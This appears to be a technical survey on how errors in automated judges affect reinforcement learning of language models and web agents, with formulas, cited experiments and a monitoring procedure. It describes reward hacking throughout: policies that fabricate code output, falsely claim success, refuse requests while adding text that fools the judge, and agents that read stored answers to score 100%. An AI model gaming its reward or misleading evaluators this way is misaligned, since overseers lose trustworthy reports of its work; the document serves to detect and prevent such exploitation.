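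GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $f$ and leaves only the part that depends on $J$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a policy. Let $p$ be the share of attempts at a task that fail, and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the proxy reward. On average, a success then gets an advantage that is $J/\sigma(p)$ higher than a failure's. In the simplest case, with one way to succeed and one way to fail, the share of failures changes at the rate

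$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Failures die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive $J$ change how long training takes but not where it ends.

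For example, WebJudge running on o4-mini has a $J$ of 0.45 on Rosset and colleagues' in-house set. For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the difference in advantage is 0.97, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge, so learning would start about 40% as fast. The WebVoyager and WebJudge configurations that Rosset and colleagues tested all have a $J$ between 0.28 and 0.54. If their errors were random, any of them could eventually train a good agent.

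Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random:

| Failures approved | Successes rejected | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
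| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model solved 12.8% before training, so training with a judge only slightly worse than guessing removed nearly all of its ability. The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives here. The formula suggests this is because, when a policy usually fails, a judge that approves 70% of failures has a much larger $\sigma$, so the same $J$ produces a smaller difference in advantage. The effect should reverse late in training, when the policy usually succeeds.

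These runs confirm the predicted direction of learning but not the predicted endpoint, because no noisy run caught up with the clean one before training stopped. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of judge errors and found that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The theory doesn't always hold. In one experiment they describe, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, although $J$ was still positive, at 0.4.

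### How good a judge has to be

The most encouraging evidence comes from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they inverted every result in randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of groups inverted, the policy's score late in training was within one point of its score with clean training, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The margins of error are wider than these differences (at 20%, a loss of 2.9 points is plausible), so the results don't establish a safe error rate. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

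Inverting a whole group's rewards turns every advantage $A$ in it into $-A$. If this happens to a share $e$ of groups, the average advantage is

$$(1-e)A + e(-A) = (1-2e)A.$$

At 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the correct signal, pointing in the right direction.

Inverting the rewards of individual attempts did more damage than inverting those of whole groups at the same rate. The best score was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted, and 0.864 with 10% of attempts inverted independently. Groups in which every attempt fails may explain part of the gap. Inverting every reward in such a group leaves all eight equal, so the group produces no update. With independent inversion, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight failures is rewarded, and if only one is, it gets the largest possible advantage.

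Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it rose. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each judge was used in only one run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

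The closest evidence for agents comes from Yang and colleagues, whose small judge disagreed with GPT-4.1 on a tenth of trajectories but trained a web agent about as well. An imperfect judge can therefore be enough, but the results with the 4-billion-parameter judge show that a judge has to do more than find most of the successes.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Both error rates stay the same throughout training if the errors are random, but if the errors are systematic, the rates change as the policy learns which attempts get approved. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated this effect with sums of several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added one deliberate fault at a time to the checker and trained two models against each faulty version, using the exact checker to measure true success. Before training, the models solved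 about 20% of the sums.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Approves half of the failures at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
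| Approves any answer containing a harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Approves any answer containing a word linked to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

**Delay** means the policy learns more slowly but ends up near the normal level. Systematic false negatives mostly had this effect, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever caused the rejections. Even when a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

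A **plateau** occurs when the checker approves almost everything before the policy has mastered the task. When near misses counted as correct, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly all attempts in a group then received the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from.

In a **collapse**, true success falls during training. In this case, the policy learned the behaviour that normally came with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. It wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. The checker rewarded this whether or not the result was right, so the policy lost the ability to do the sums.

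To predict which of these happens, Egashira and colleagues compute the conditional advantage of a trigger (the feature that sets off the false positive):

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*.$$

$S$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that attempt $i$ would get from a perfect judge. $C$ is positive if the trigger tends to appear in good attempts. They tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

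| Attempts with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally linked to bad work, but only the common one caused a collapse. The rare one faded as the policy learned to solve the sums properly. Phrases linked to good work spread in both cases and led to plateaus.

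A checker's initial error rate doesn't show how much it will harm the policy. Approving half of the failures at random lowered Qwen3's score by about three points, while a checker with a very low initial false-positive rate could still cause a complete collapse. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the near-miss rule stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the right answer. The stricter checker started with fewer false positives than the original but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed the policy towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

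The outcome also depends on the policy. The word that caused the collapse had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never used it. The trigger has to work reliably, too. When it worked on the checker only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting it. Larger size doesn't seem to protect a model, since a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 showed the same three outcomes.

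### Which weaknesses a policy finds

Real judges have many weaknesses, and a policy can only learn to use the ones that it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure this with **exposure**, the expected number of rewards that a worthless pattern earns per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{share of attempts with the pattern} \times \text{share of those that the judge approves},$$

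where $N$ is the number of attempts per step. With 256 attempts, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and has a 30% approval rate earns $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.30 = 1.5$ rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and has an 80% approval rate earns 1.0. By this measure the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though an audit of the judge alone would make the second look more serious.

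Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language model's judgment as the only reward. They looked for 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. The policy almost never produced these by itself (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so they mixed them into its fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3% to 4% each. They recorded each pattern's exposure before training.

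The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest approval rate in only six of these runs, and was the most frequent in only two. Six further runs used just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either less frequent or had a lower approval rate. In all six, the policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first.

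Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take over. Before each takeover, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to takeover. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs, so neither pattern in the example above would be likely to do so within those runs' 300 steps, though either might in a longer run.

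To gain on average, a pattern must also win the judge's approval more often than the other attempts in its group. In one run, a pattern with a 30% approval rate did not become more common because the judge approved 26% of all attempts. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying a pattern's frequency by its margin over the average approval rate. This can change the ranking. If the judge in the example approves 20% of all attempts, the first pattern scores $0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$ and the second $0.005 \times 0.60 = 0.003$. Both measures identified the right pattern in all 12 runs, so it makes sense to compute both.

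A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was right on 93.3%, and only one of three policies exploited it. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also more likely to accept some empty ones.

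Exposure predicts only the first takeover. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern, which the judge approved more often, had replaced the first by step 300. Blocking the winning pattern with a rule didn't prevent exploitation. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues tried this, a different pattern took over, 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

### Why hard tasks are riskier

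All 12 cases of exploitation came from problems the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took over, even with an exposure of 9.4. The judges were equally easy to fool on both sets, but a false positive was worth more on the hard problems.

If a share $q$ of a group of eight gets approved, each approved attempt has an advantage of

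$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A lone approved attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six approved attempts gets about 0.5. (The 2.65 given earlier for a lone approval uses a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.) In the actual runs, the average advantage was about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where an empty answer was also compared with many correct ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

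This is a good reason to start training on tasks the policy can already do fairly often. Another is that, according to Rad and colleagues' equation, learning with an accurate judge is fastest when the policy succeeds about half the time.

### How failures can spread while the reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a judge that approves every success but also some failures. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that the judge approves, and $h$ the share of approved attempts that failed. The true success rate is then $a(1-h)$. If $a$ rises from 40% to 60% while $h$ rises from 25% to 60%, the training reward rises by half, but the true success rate falls from 30% to 24%.

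They identify two forces that change $h$. The first always raises it. Approved failures contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the approvals, so they are reinforced more strongly as they become more common. The second can raise or lower it, depending on whether the changes that turn rejected attempts into successes also favour approved failures. In the shoe task, for example, successful runs reach checkout and most rejected ones don't. If runs that never check the cart reach checkout even more reliably than successful runs, learning to reach checkout will help them more than it helps correct purchases.

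A false positive can spread even if it earns no more than a real success. Rad and colleagues show that when several correct methods earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start tends to crowd out the others. Their mathematics depends only on the reward, so it should apply equally to failures that the judge always approves. If the agent initially accepts the warranty more often than it declines it, and the judge approves both kinds of run, accepting may crowd out declining. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes rewarded false positives as attractors for this reason, and proposes learning only from rejections, which are often more reliable. Rejections are plausibly more reliable when the agent is weak. If it succeeds 20% of the time, about 90% of the rejections by WebJudge with o4-mini would be right, compared with 43% of its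 approvals.

The training record can't show whether the runs the judge approves are successes or failures. The judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the rewards, gradients and policies are also the same. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can tell the two cases apart, however much data it has. Someone therefore has to check at least some of the approved runs independently.

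### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to contradict Plesner and colleagues. An earlier study had reported that a mathematics model trained entirely on wrong reference answers did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on wrong answers scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

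People had made errors in 62% of a sample of 600 training examples for writing database queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version. Several algorithms designed to cope with noisy rewards didn't recover the losses on the mathematics problems.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by pointing out that they concern different errors. Plesner and colleagues mostly flipped rewards at random, and redrew the flips each time a problem came up. Zhu and Kang used a fixed set of wrong mathematics answers taken from the same model's failed attempts, so the policy could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

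This explanation seems right, and results with model judges support it. Plesner and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge made errors that depended on the program and did far worse than their random flips. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a real judge ended up giving one stock phrase in 94% of its outputs.

Some systematic errors are fairly harmless, though. In another case Gupta and Joshi describe, weak unit tests accepted wrong programs. Training reward rose by about eight points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the false positives didn't spread over 800 steps. The tests were weak only on certain problems, so the policy probably had no general trick to learn.

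### What carries over to long agent tasks

Gupta and Joshi found audits of judges for long agent tasks, but no studies of how the judges' errors affect training. The experiments described above all used single responses, mostly from small models, with no websites or tools to operate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) is slightly closer to agent tasks because it covers checkers for tool calls, along with those for mathematics and code. It found that realistic bugs in these checkers create whole regions of wrong outputs that earn a reward, and that simple optimisation methods can find these regions. But checking the format of a tool call is much simpler than judging a 30-step purchase.

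The algebra should carry over, because GRPO computes advantages in the same way for a sum and for a shopping trip. So should the distinction between types of error, though agents may have different proportions of each:

| Type of error | Possible example with agents | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | The judge gives different verdicts on identical runs | Slower learning |
| Tied to the task | The judge misreads an instruction and rejects every attempt | No learning on that task |
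| Rejects a valid method | A script doesn't accept changes made from the command line | The agent avoids the method |
| Approves something the agent can produce | The judge believes a confident final message | Plateau or collapse |

Many of the false positives found in audits of agent judges belong in the last row. Judges accept claims of success and pages that look like the end of a task, and an agent can learn to produce both. A positive $J$ is therefore much less reassuring for these judges than the theory of random errors implies.

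Exposure may also be much higher for agents. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because the policy hardly ever produced them. Agents often claim success falsely on their own, and in Advani's study they did so in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time and falsely claims success in half of those failures, and the judge accepts half of those claims. In 256 attempts, the agent would receive about 51 undeserved rewards. In the main mathematics runs, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern was 1.92.

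Rarer shortcuts could also have time to spread. In a training run of about 54,000 trajectories, like Yang and colleagues', a shortcut that appeared in 2% of attempts and was approved 70% of the time would be rewarded about 750 times, even if it never became more common. That is near the top of the range that preceded takeovers in the mathematics runs. The number needed could be quite different for agents, but long training runs give a policy many chances to find a shortcut.

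Whether an agent's performance plateaus or collapses probably depends on whether it can take the shortcut and still do the task. An agent can write a confident final message and still buy the right shoes, so rewarding the message might only slow the agent's improvement or end it early. But if the agent learns to accept the unwanted warranty every time, its true success rate on the shoe task is zero.

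The speed and completeness of the collapses are the findings least certain to carry over to agents. A model answering an arithmetic problem can replace its whole answer with a shortcut, while an agent usually has to complete many correct steps before its shortcut earns a reward. This could slow exploitation and preserve some useful skills, such as searching and filling in forms. It could also make exploitation harder to notice, because most of the run would still look competent.

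## Detecting exploitation during a training run

The clearest example of exploitation in a web agent comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained the same policy on live websites with each of three judges: GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter judge they had distilled from it, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size used without further training. With GPT-4.1 and the distilled judge, training reward and evaluated success improved together. With Qwen3-VL-8B, training reward was higher than in the other runs but evaluated success was much lower, so choosing an agent by training reward alone would have selected the worst one.

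Yang and colleagues published this comparison as curves, with no benchmark scores for the exploited run, and they don't describe what its policy learned to do. GPT-4.1 judged success in the curves. The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is more convincing because GPT-4.1 had no part in that run's reward, but the two healthy curves are less convincing because GPT-4.1 was either their training judge or its teacher. Benchmark results scored by a different judge, o4-mini, give some further evidence that those two runs improved the agent. On Online-Mind2Web, its success rate rose from 47.0% before reinforcement learning to 67.0% with GPT-4.1's reward and 67.3% with the distilled judge's.

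A gap between training reward and evaluated success can also have causes other than exploitation. When Yang and colleagues used each batch of trajectories for three rounds of updates instead of two, training reward stayed high while evaluated success peaked early and then fell. They attribute this to the heavy reuse of old trajectories. The judge was presumably their default, GPT-4.1. To find the cause of such a gap, a developer can re-score the training trajectories with a more reliable judge. If it confirms the successes, the policy has probably overfitted to its training tasks. If it finds many rewarded failures, the policy is exploiting the training judge.

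### A policy that also misled the evaluator

All of this assumes that the evaluating judge is right. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the evaluating judge was wrong. The policies answered general user requests and did no agent tasks. The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model, as the "gold" judge and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores. Some scored answers immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the gold judge scored the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out requests.

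| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's score for the policies at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| Same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, first imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
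| Reasoning, 8 billion, first imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

(Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also works for numerical scores.)

Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict which judges the policies would exploit. They exploited the judge with the best agreement, and they exploited only one of two judges that scored within 0.1 of each other. Larger judges without reasoning delayed exploitation but never prevented it.

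The policies in the last two rows looked successful because the gold judge's scores for them rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused each request and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

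The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with a baseline's in the Arena-Hard benchmark. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of several leading models of the time. It scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's harder prompts, and the other two trained policies did worse than this one on the benchmark.

The gold judge never supplied the reward in these runs, but the small judges had learned to reason like it, so a policy that learned to fool a small judge could fool the gold judge too. Yang and colleagues' judge was likewise distilled from GPT-4.1, so a policy trained against it could have learned to fool both. The o4-mini results make this unlikely, but the GPT-4.1 curve couldn't have ruled it out.

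### Rubric scores that rose while accuracy fell

A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this at Scale AI with 7-billion-parameter policies that answered medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). The judge scored each answer against a rubric for that question. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect the reward.

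Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and computed the share that the panel rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t} J_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t}}.$$

$N_{k,t}$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous one, $J_{k,t}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

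The trend is more informative than the level. Answers vary between checkpoints, so newly credited criteria include many that the training judge credited by mistake, even if the policy hasn't changed. Some of the 15% to 28% may also be the panel's errors, since its members were only about as accurate as the strong training judge when compared with human experts.

The weak judge's reward was at or near its highest at the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Still, the harm was modest in medical runs at three policy sizes, where the checkpoint with the highest training reward had a panel score less than 2% below the best.

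On the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the policy learned to write long answers that contained more facts and more errors. The result may be exaggerated, because the panel's instructions for judging without rubrics were to rank a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one.

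HealthBench didn't reveal this problem. The policy trained with the strong judge kept most of its HealthBench gains to the end of training, probably because HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward responses for what they include. A web agent's judge will similarly miss extras, such as the unwanted warranty, if its criteria don't rule them out.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric $C$ along with the question $x$, sample an answer $o$, and measure how much less probable the answer is when the policy sees only the question:

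$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. But it only tracks how well the policy meets the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. They tested it on written answers, and it may not work for agents.

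### A monitoring procedure

Exploitation can spread quickly once it starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers, in the judge for each of eight training runs. The policy exploited the bias in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. Audits only at the start and end of training would have missed both the onset and the rapid increase. For an agent with about 100 large updates, auditing every ten updates seems reasonable.

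1. Audit the judge and the starting policy before the first update. Label enough failures to put a useful upper limit on the false-positive rate, and estimate the exposure of each pattern that the judge wrongly approves. Include patterns that look harmless. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the policy exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. This audit can't find shortcuts that the starting policy never takes.

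2. Choose a separate, more expensive judge and a set of held-out tasks, and keep both out of the reward, along with all human labels. Don't turn the separate judge's verdicts into a penalty either, or the policy may learn to mislead that judge too. The held-out tasks should resemble the training tasks. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the exploited bias lowered the policy's score on a test of instruction-following to 23.7, compared with 33.3 after clean training. Its score on Arena-Hard, a more general test, was 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training.

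3. At each audit, measure the false-positive rate again on trajectories from the current policy. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this at the start and end of training at least, because a judge's errors change with the model it is judging. In one study they describe, a judge approved 32% of the failures of weak models but 83% of those of strong ones. That study involved no reinforcement learning. A cheap addition is to look closely at tasks that the judge rejected at the previous audit and now approves, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with criteria.

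4. Include tasks that no agent can complete, such as buying a size that a cloned shop doesn't stock. The outcome reward should always be zero, so every approval is an error and nobody has to label anything. Wahi discovered the value of such tasks by accident, while optimising prompts for contract review. Some agents had found the stored answers and scored 100% on 47 cases. Their success on a case that was impossible to pass honestly gave them away, and the true score was 68.1%. Run these tasks only at audits, because in training a wrong approval would reinforce the failure. They can't reveal every error. An agent that buys the right shoes with an unwanted warranty will never do so in a shop where the shoes are out of stock.

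5. Investigate sudden changes in the length of runs, when they stop, and how their final answers read. A change isn't proof of exploitation. In Yang and colleagues' healthy run, the average number of steps fell from 14.0 to 8.9, while the agent wrote more at each step. A better score isn't proof of progress either. Wahi's optimiser raised the score for an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using words that the judge liked, without making the agent any better at finding problems in contracts.

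6. Decide in advance what will stop the run. It is easy to explain away a bad audit while the training reward is still rising. Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which two measures both passed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. Real runs have no clean score, but the false-positive rate and the approvals of impossible tasks can play the same roles.

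A model can help with the fifth step. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the outputs and scores from a run, with tools to compare early and late checkpoints. It found exploitation in all six runs, usually within about 20 steps of the true start. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time each missed three of the six, probably because a single answer can look normal until you compare it with earlier ones. The main comparison included only exploited runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

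Exploitation can also be missing from the training log. Yang and colleagues discard any group of attempts that all received the same reward, which is sensible because such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. But this also discards the group for any task where the policy fools the judge on every attempt, so the logged reward should include discarded groups.

In a run as long as Yang and colleagues', using the separate judge on 200 trajectories at each of nine audits would take only about 3% of the model calls needed to judge every training trajectory.

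### A worked example

The following training log is invented. The training judge approves 80% of real successes throughout. At each checkpoint, people label a random sample of held-out runs, and the agent makes 50 attempts at impossible tasks.

| Step | Proxy reward | True success | False-positive rate | Precision | Impossible attempts approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 27.5% | 30% | 5% | 87% | 2 of 50 |
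| 100 | 40.4% | 45% | 8% | 89% | 3 of 50 |
| 150 | 48.0% | 50% | 16% | 83% | 9 of 50 |
| 200 | 59.7% | 42% | 45% | 56% | 26 of 50 |

The proxy reward is the share of all attempts that the reward model approves, including both successes and failures. At step 150, half of the attempts succeed, and the model approves 80% of the successes and 16% of the failures, so the proxy reward is 0.80 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 48%.

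Suppose the team decided before the run to pause if the false-positive rate reached 15% and the judge approved at least 5 of the 50 impossible attempts. Both conditions are met at step 150, so training pauses even though true success is still rising. A rule based only on a drop in true success would have let the run continue to step 200.

Precision gives a later warning than the false-positive rate. Between steps 50 and 100, the judge approves a larger share of failures, but precision still improves slightly because the policy produces more real successes. The source of the added reward is more revealing. The proxy reward rises by 12.9 points over those steps, of which 0.9 come from approved failures, and by 7.6 points between steps 100 and 150, of which 3.6 come from approved failures. After step 150, approved successes decline and approved failures account for the entire increase.

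A pause is better than an immediate stop because audits are noisy. If the team had labelled 100 failures at each checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would be 4% to 15% at step 100 and 10% to 24% at step 150. These intervals overlap, so the team should label more runs from step 150 and read the failures that the judge approved. If many of those failures share a feature, such as a confident final message, the team should end the training run.

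The team should keep the checkpoint from step 150, which has the highest true success rate. If they want to continue training with a better judge, it is probably safer to restart from step 100, before failures made up much of the new reward. If they had let the run finish, they could still have gone back to step 150, as long as they had saved it. Choosing step 200 for its proxy reward would be a serious mistake, because its true success rate is 8 points lower than at step 150.

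The success rates are noisy as well. With 300 held-out tasks, a difference of 5 points between two checkpoints could easily be chance, and small test sets are much worse. Wahi reports that most of the held-out sets in that project had four to eight cases, so one case moved the result by 12 to 25 points. Live websites add more noise. Of 100 failed runs that Yang and colleagues examined, 51 failed because of problems such as blocked pages and CAPTCHAs. A fall in measured success may only mean that a few sites have started to block the agent.

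### When both judges make the same mistakes

The example assumes that people label every audited run. Suppose the team relies on a separate judge instead, and it recognises every real success but also accepts 80% of the failures that fool the training judge. The same run would then look like this:

| Step | Success, by the separate judge | False-positive rate, by the separate judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
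| 50 | 33% | 1% |
| 100 | 49% | 2% |
| 150 | 56% | 4% |
| 200 | 63% | 14% |

Success appears to rise throughout, and the false-positive rate stays below the 15% limit, so the team would keep the checkpoint from step 200. Liu and colleagues might likewise have kept their Llama policy if they hadn't read its answers.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In a simple model where every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, $n$ judges are worth

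$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a panel of three is worth only 1.6. Choosing models from different companies should help, as long as one wasn't trained to imitate another. The judge that rewarded Liu and colleagues' Llama policy was built on Alibaba's Qwen, but it had learned to reason like an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and the policy's trick also worked on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1.

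A separate judge that is too strict causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose it wrongly rejects 30% of real successes, as Rosset and colleagues' judge does, but never accepts a failure. The training judge approves most of the runs that the separate judge wrongly rejects, so these count as false positives. If the training judge's true false-positive rate stays at 5% while the policy's success rate rises from 30% to 50%, the measured false-positive rate climbs from 14% to 22%, and exploitation appears to be growing even though the policy has only improved.

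People can correct this by rechecking every run on which the two judges disagree, but that won't reveal failures that both judges accept. Within this procedure, only the impossible tasks and human labels on runs that both judges approved can reveal those. The right verdict on an impossible task is known in advance, so a mistake can be caught even if both judges make it. For the approved runs, people can label a sample. They can do this before seeing either verdict, because Rosset and colleagues' annotators tended to move toward the judge's view once they had read it.

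A small sample of approved runs is enough if the aim is only to notice a new kind of failure. If 10% of approved runs share a trick, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of those runs. The reader still has to recognise the trick. Anyone would notice Liu and colleagues' policy refusing ordinary requests, but an extra 8 dollars on an order page is much easier to miss.

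## Giving the judge better evidence

Judges often go wrong because they miss the one screenshot that matters or can't check the agent's claims. Several recent systems try to fix this by changing what evidence the judge considers and in what order. Some reduce false positives a lot, but only three of the five main systems have been used in a training run.

### Checking every screenshot against a rubric

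Rosset and colleagues built their judge, the Universal Verifier, to examine every relevant screenshot. The run in which the agent bought the right shoes and accepted an 8-dollar warranty has 24 steps, so the judge would receive 25 screenshots.

1. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone. In early versions, one call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. For the shoes, the criteria might be finding a suitable pair, putting it in the cart and completing the order. Another call checks that the criteria are independent, so that an agent that picks size 41 doesn't lose points again for checking out correctly.
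2. The model scores the run from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots. The warranty run probably gets full marks.
3. A model rates each of the 25 screenshots for relevance to every criterion. The product page rates highly for the first criterion and the checkout page for the third.
4. The system keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion (up to five in Rosset and colleagues' example). Later screenshots win ties, because they show the more recent state.
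5. A model records what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. It also checks the rubric's assumptions against the site, such as whether size 42 was in stock.
6. The model scores the rubric again with this evidence, and trusts the screenshots wherever they contradict the agent. A gap between the two scores suggests that the agent claimed something untrue. There is no gap here, because everything the agent said about the shoes was right.
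7. A separate pass looks for side effects. It finds the warranty and adds a criterion that the agent fails.
8. The model gives the outcome verdict, which is failure.

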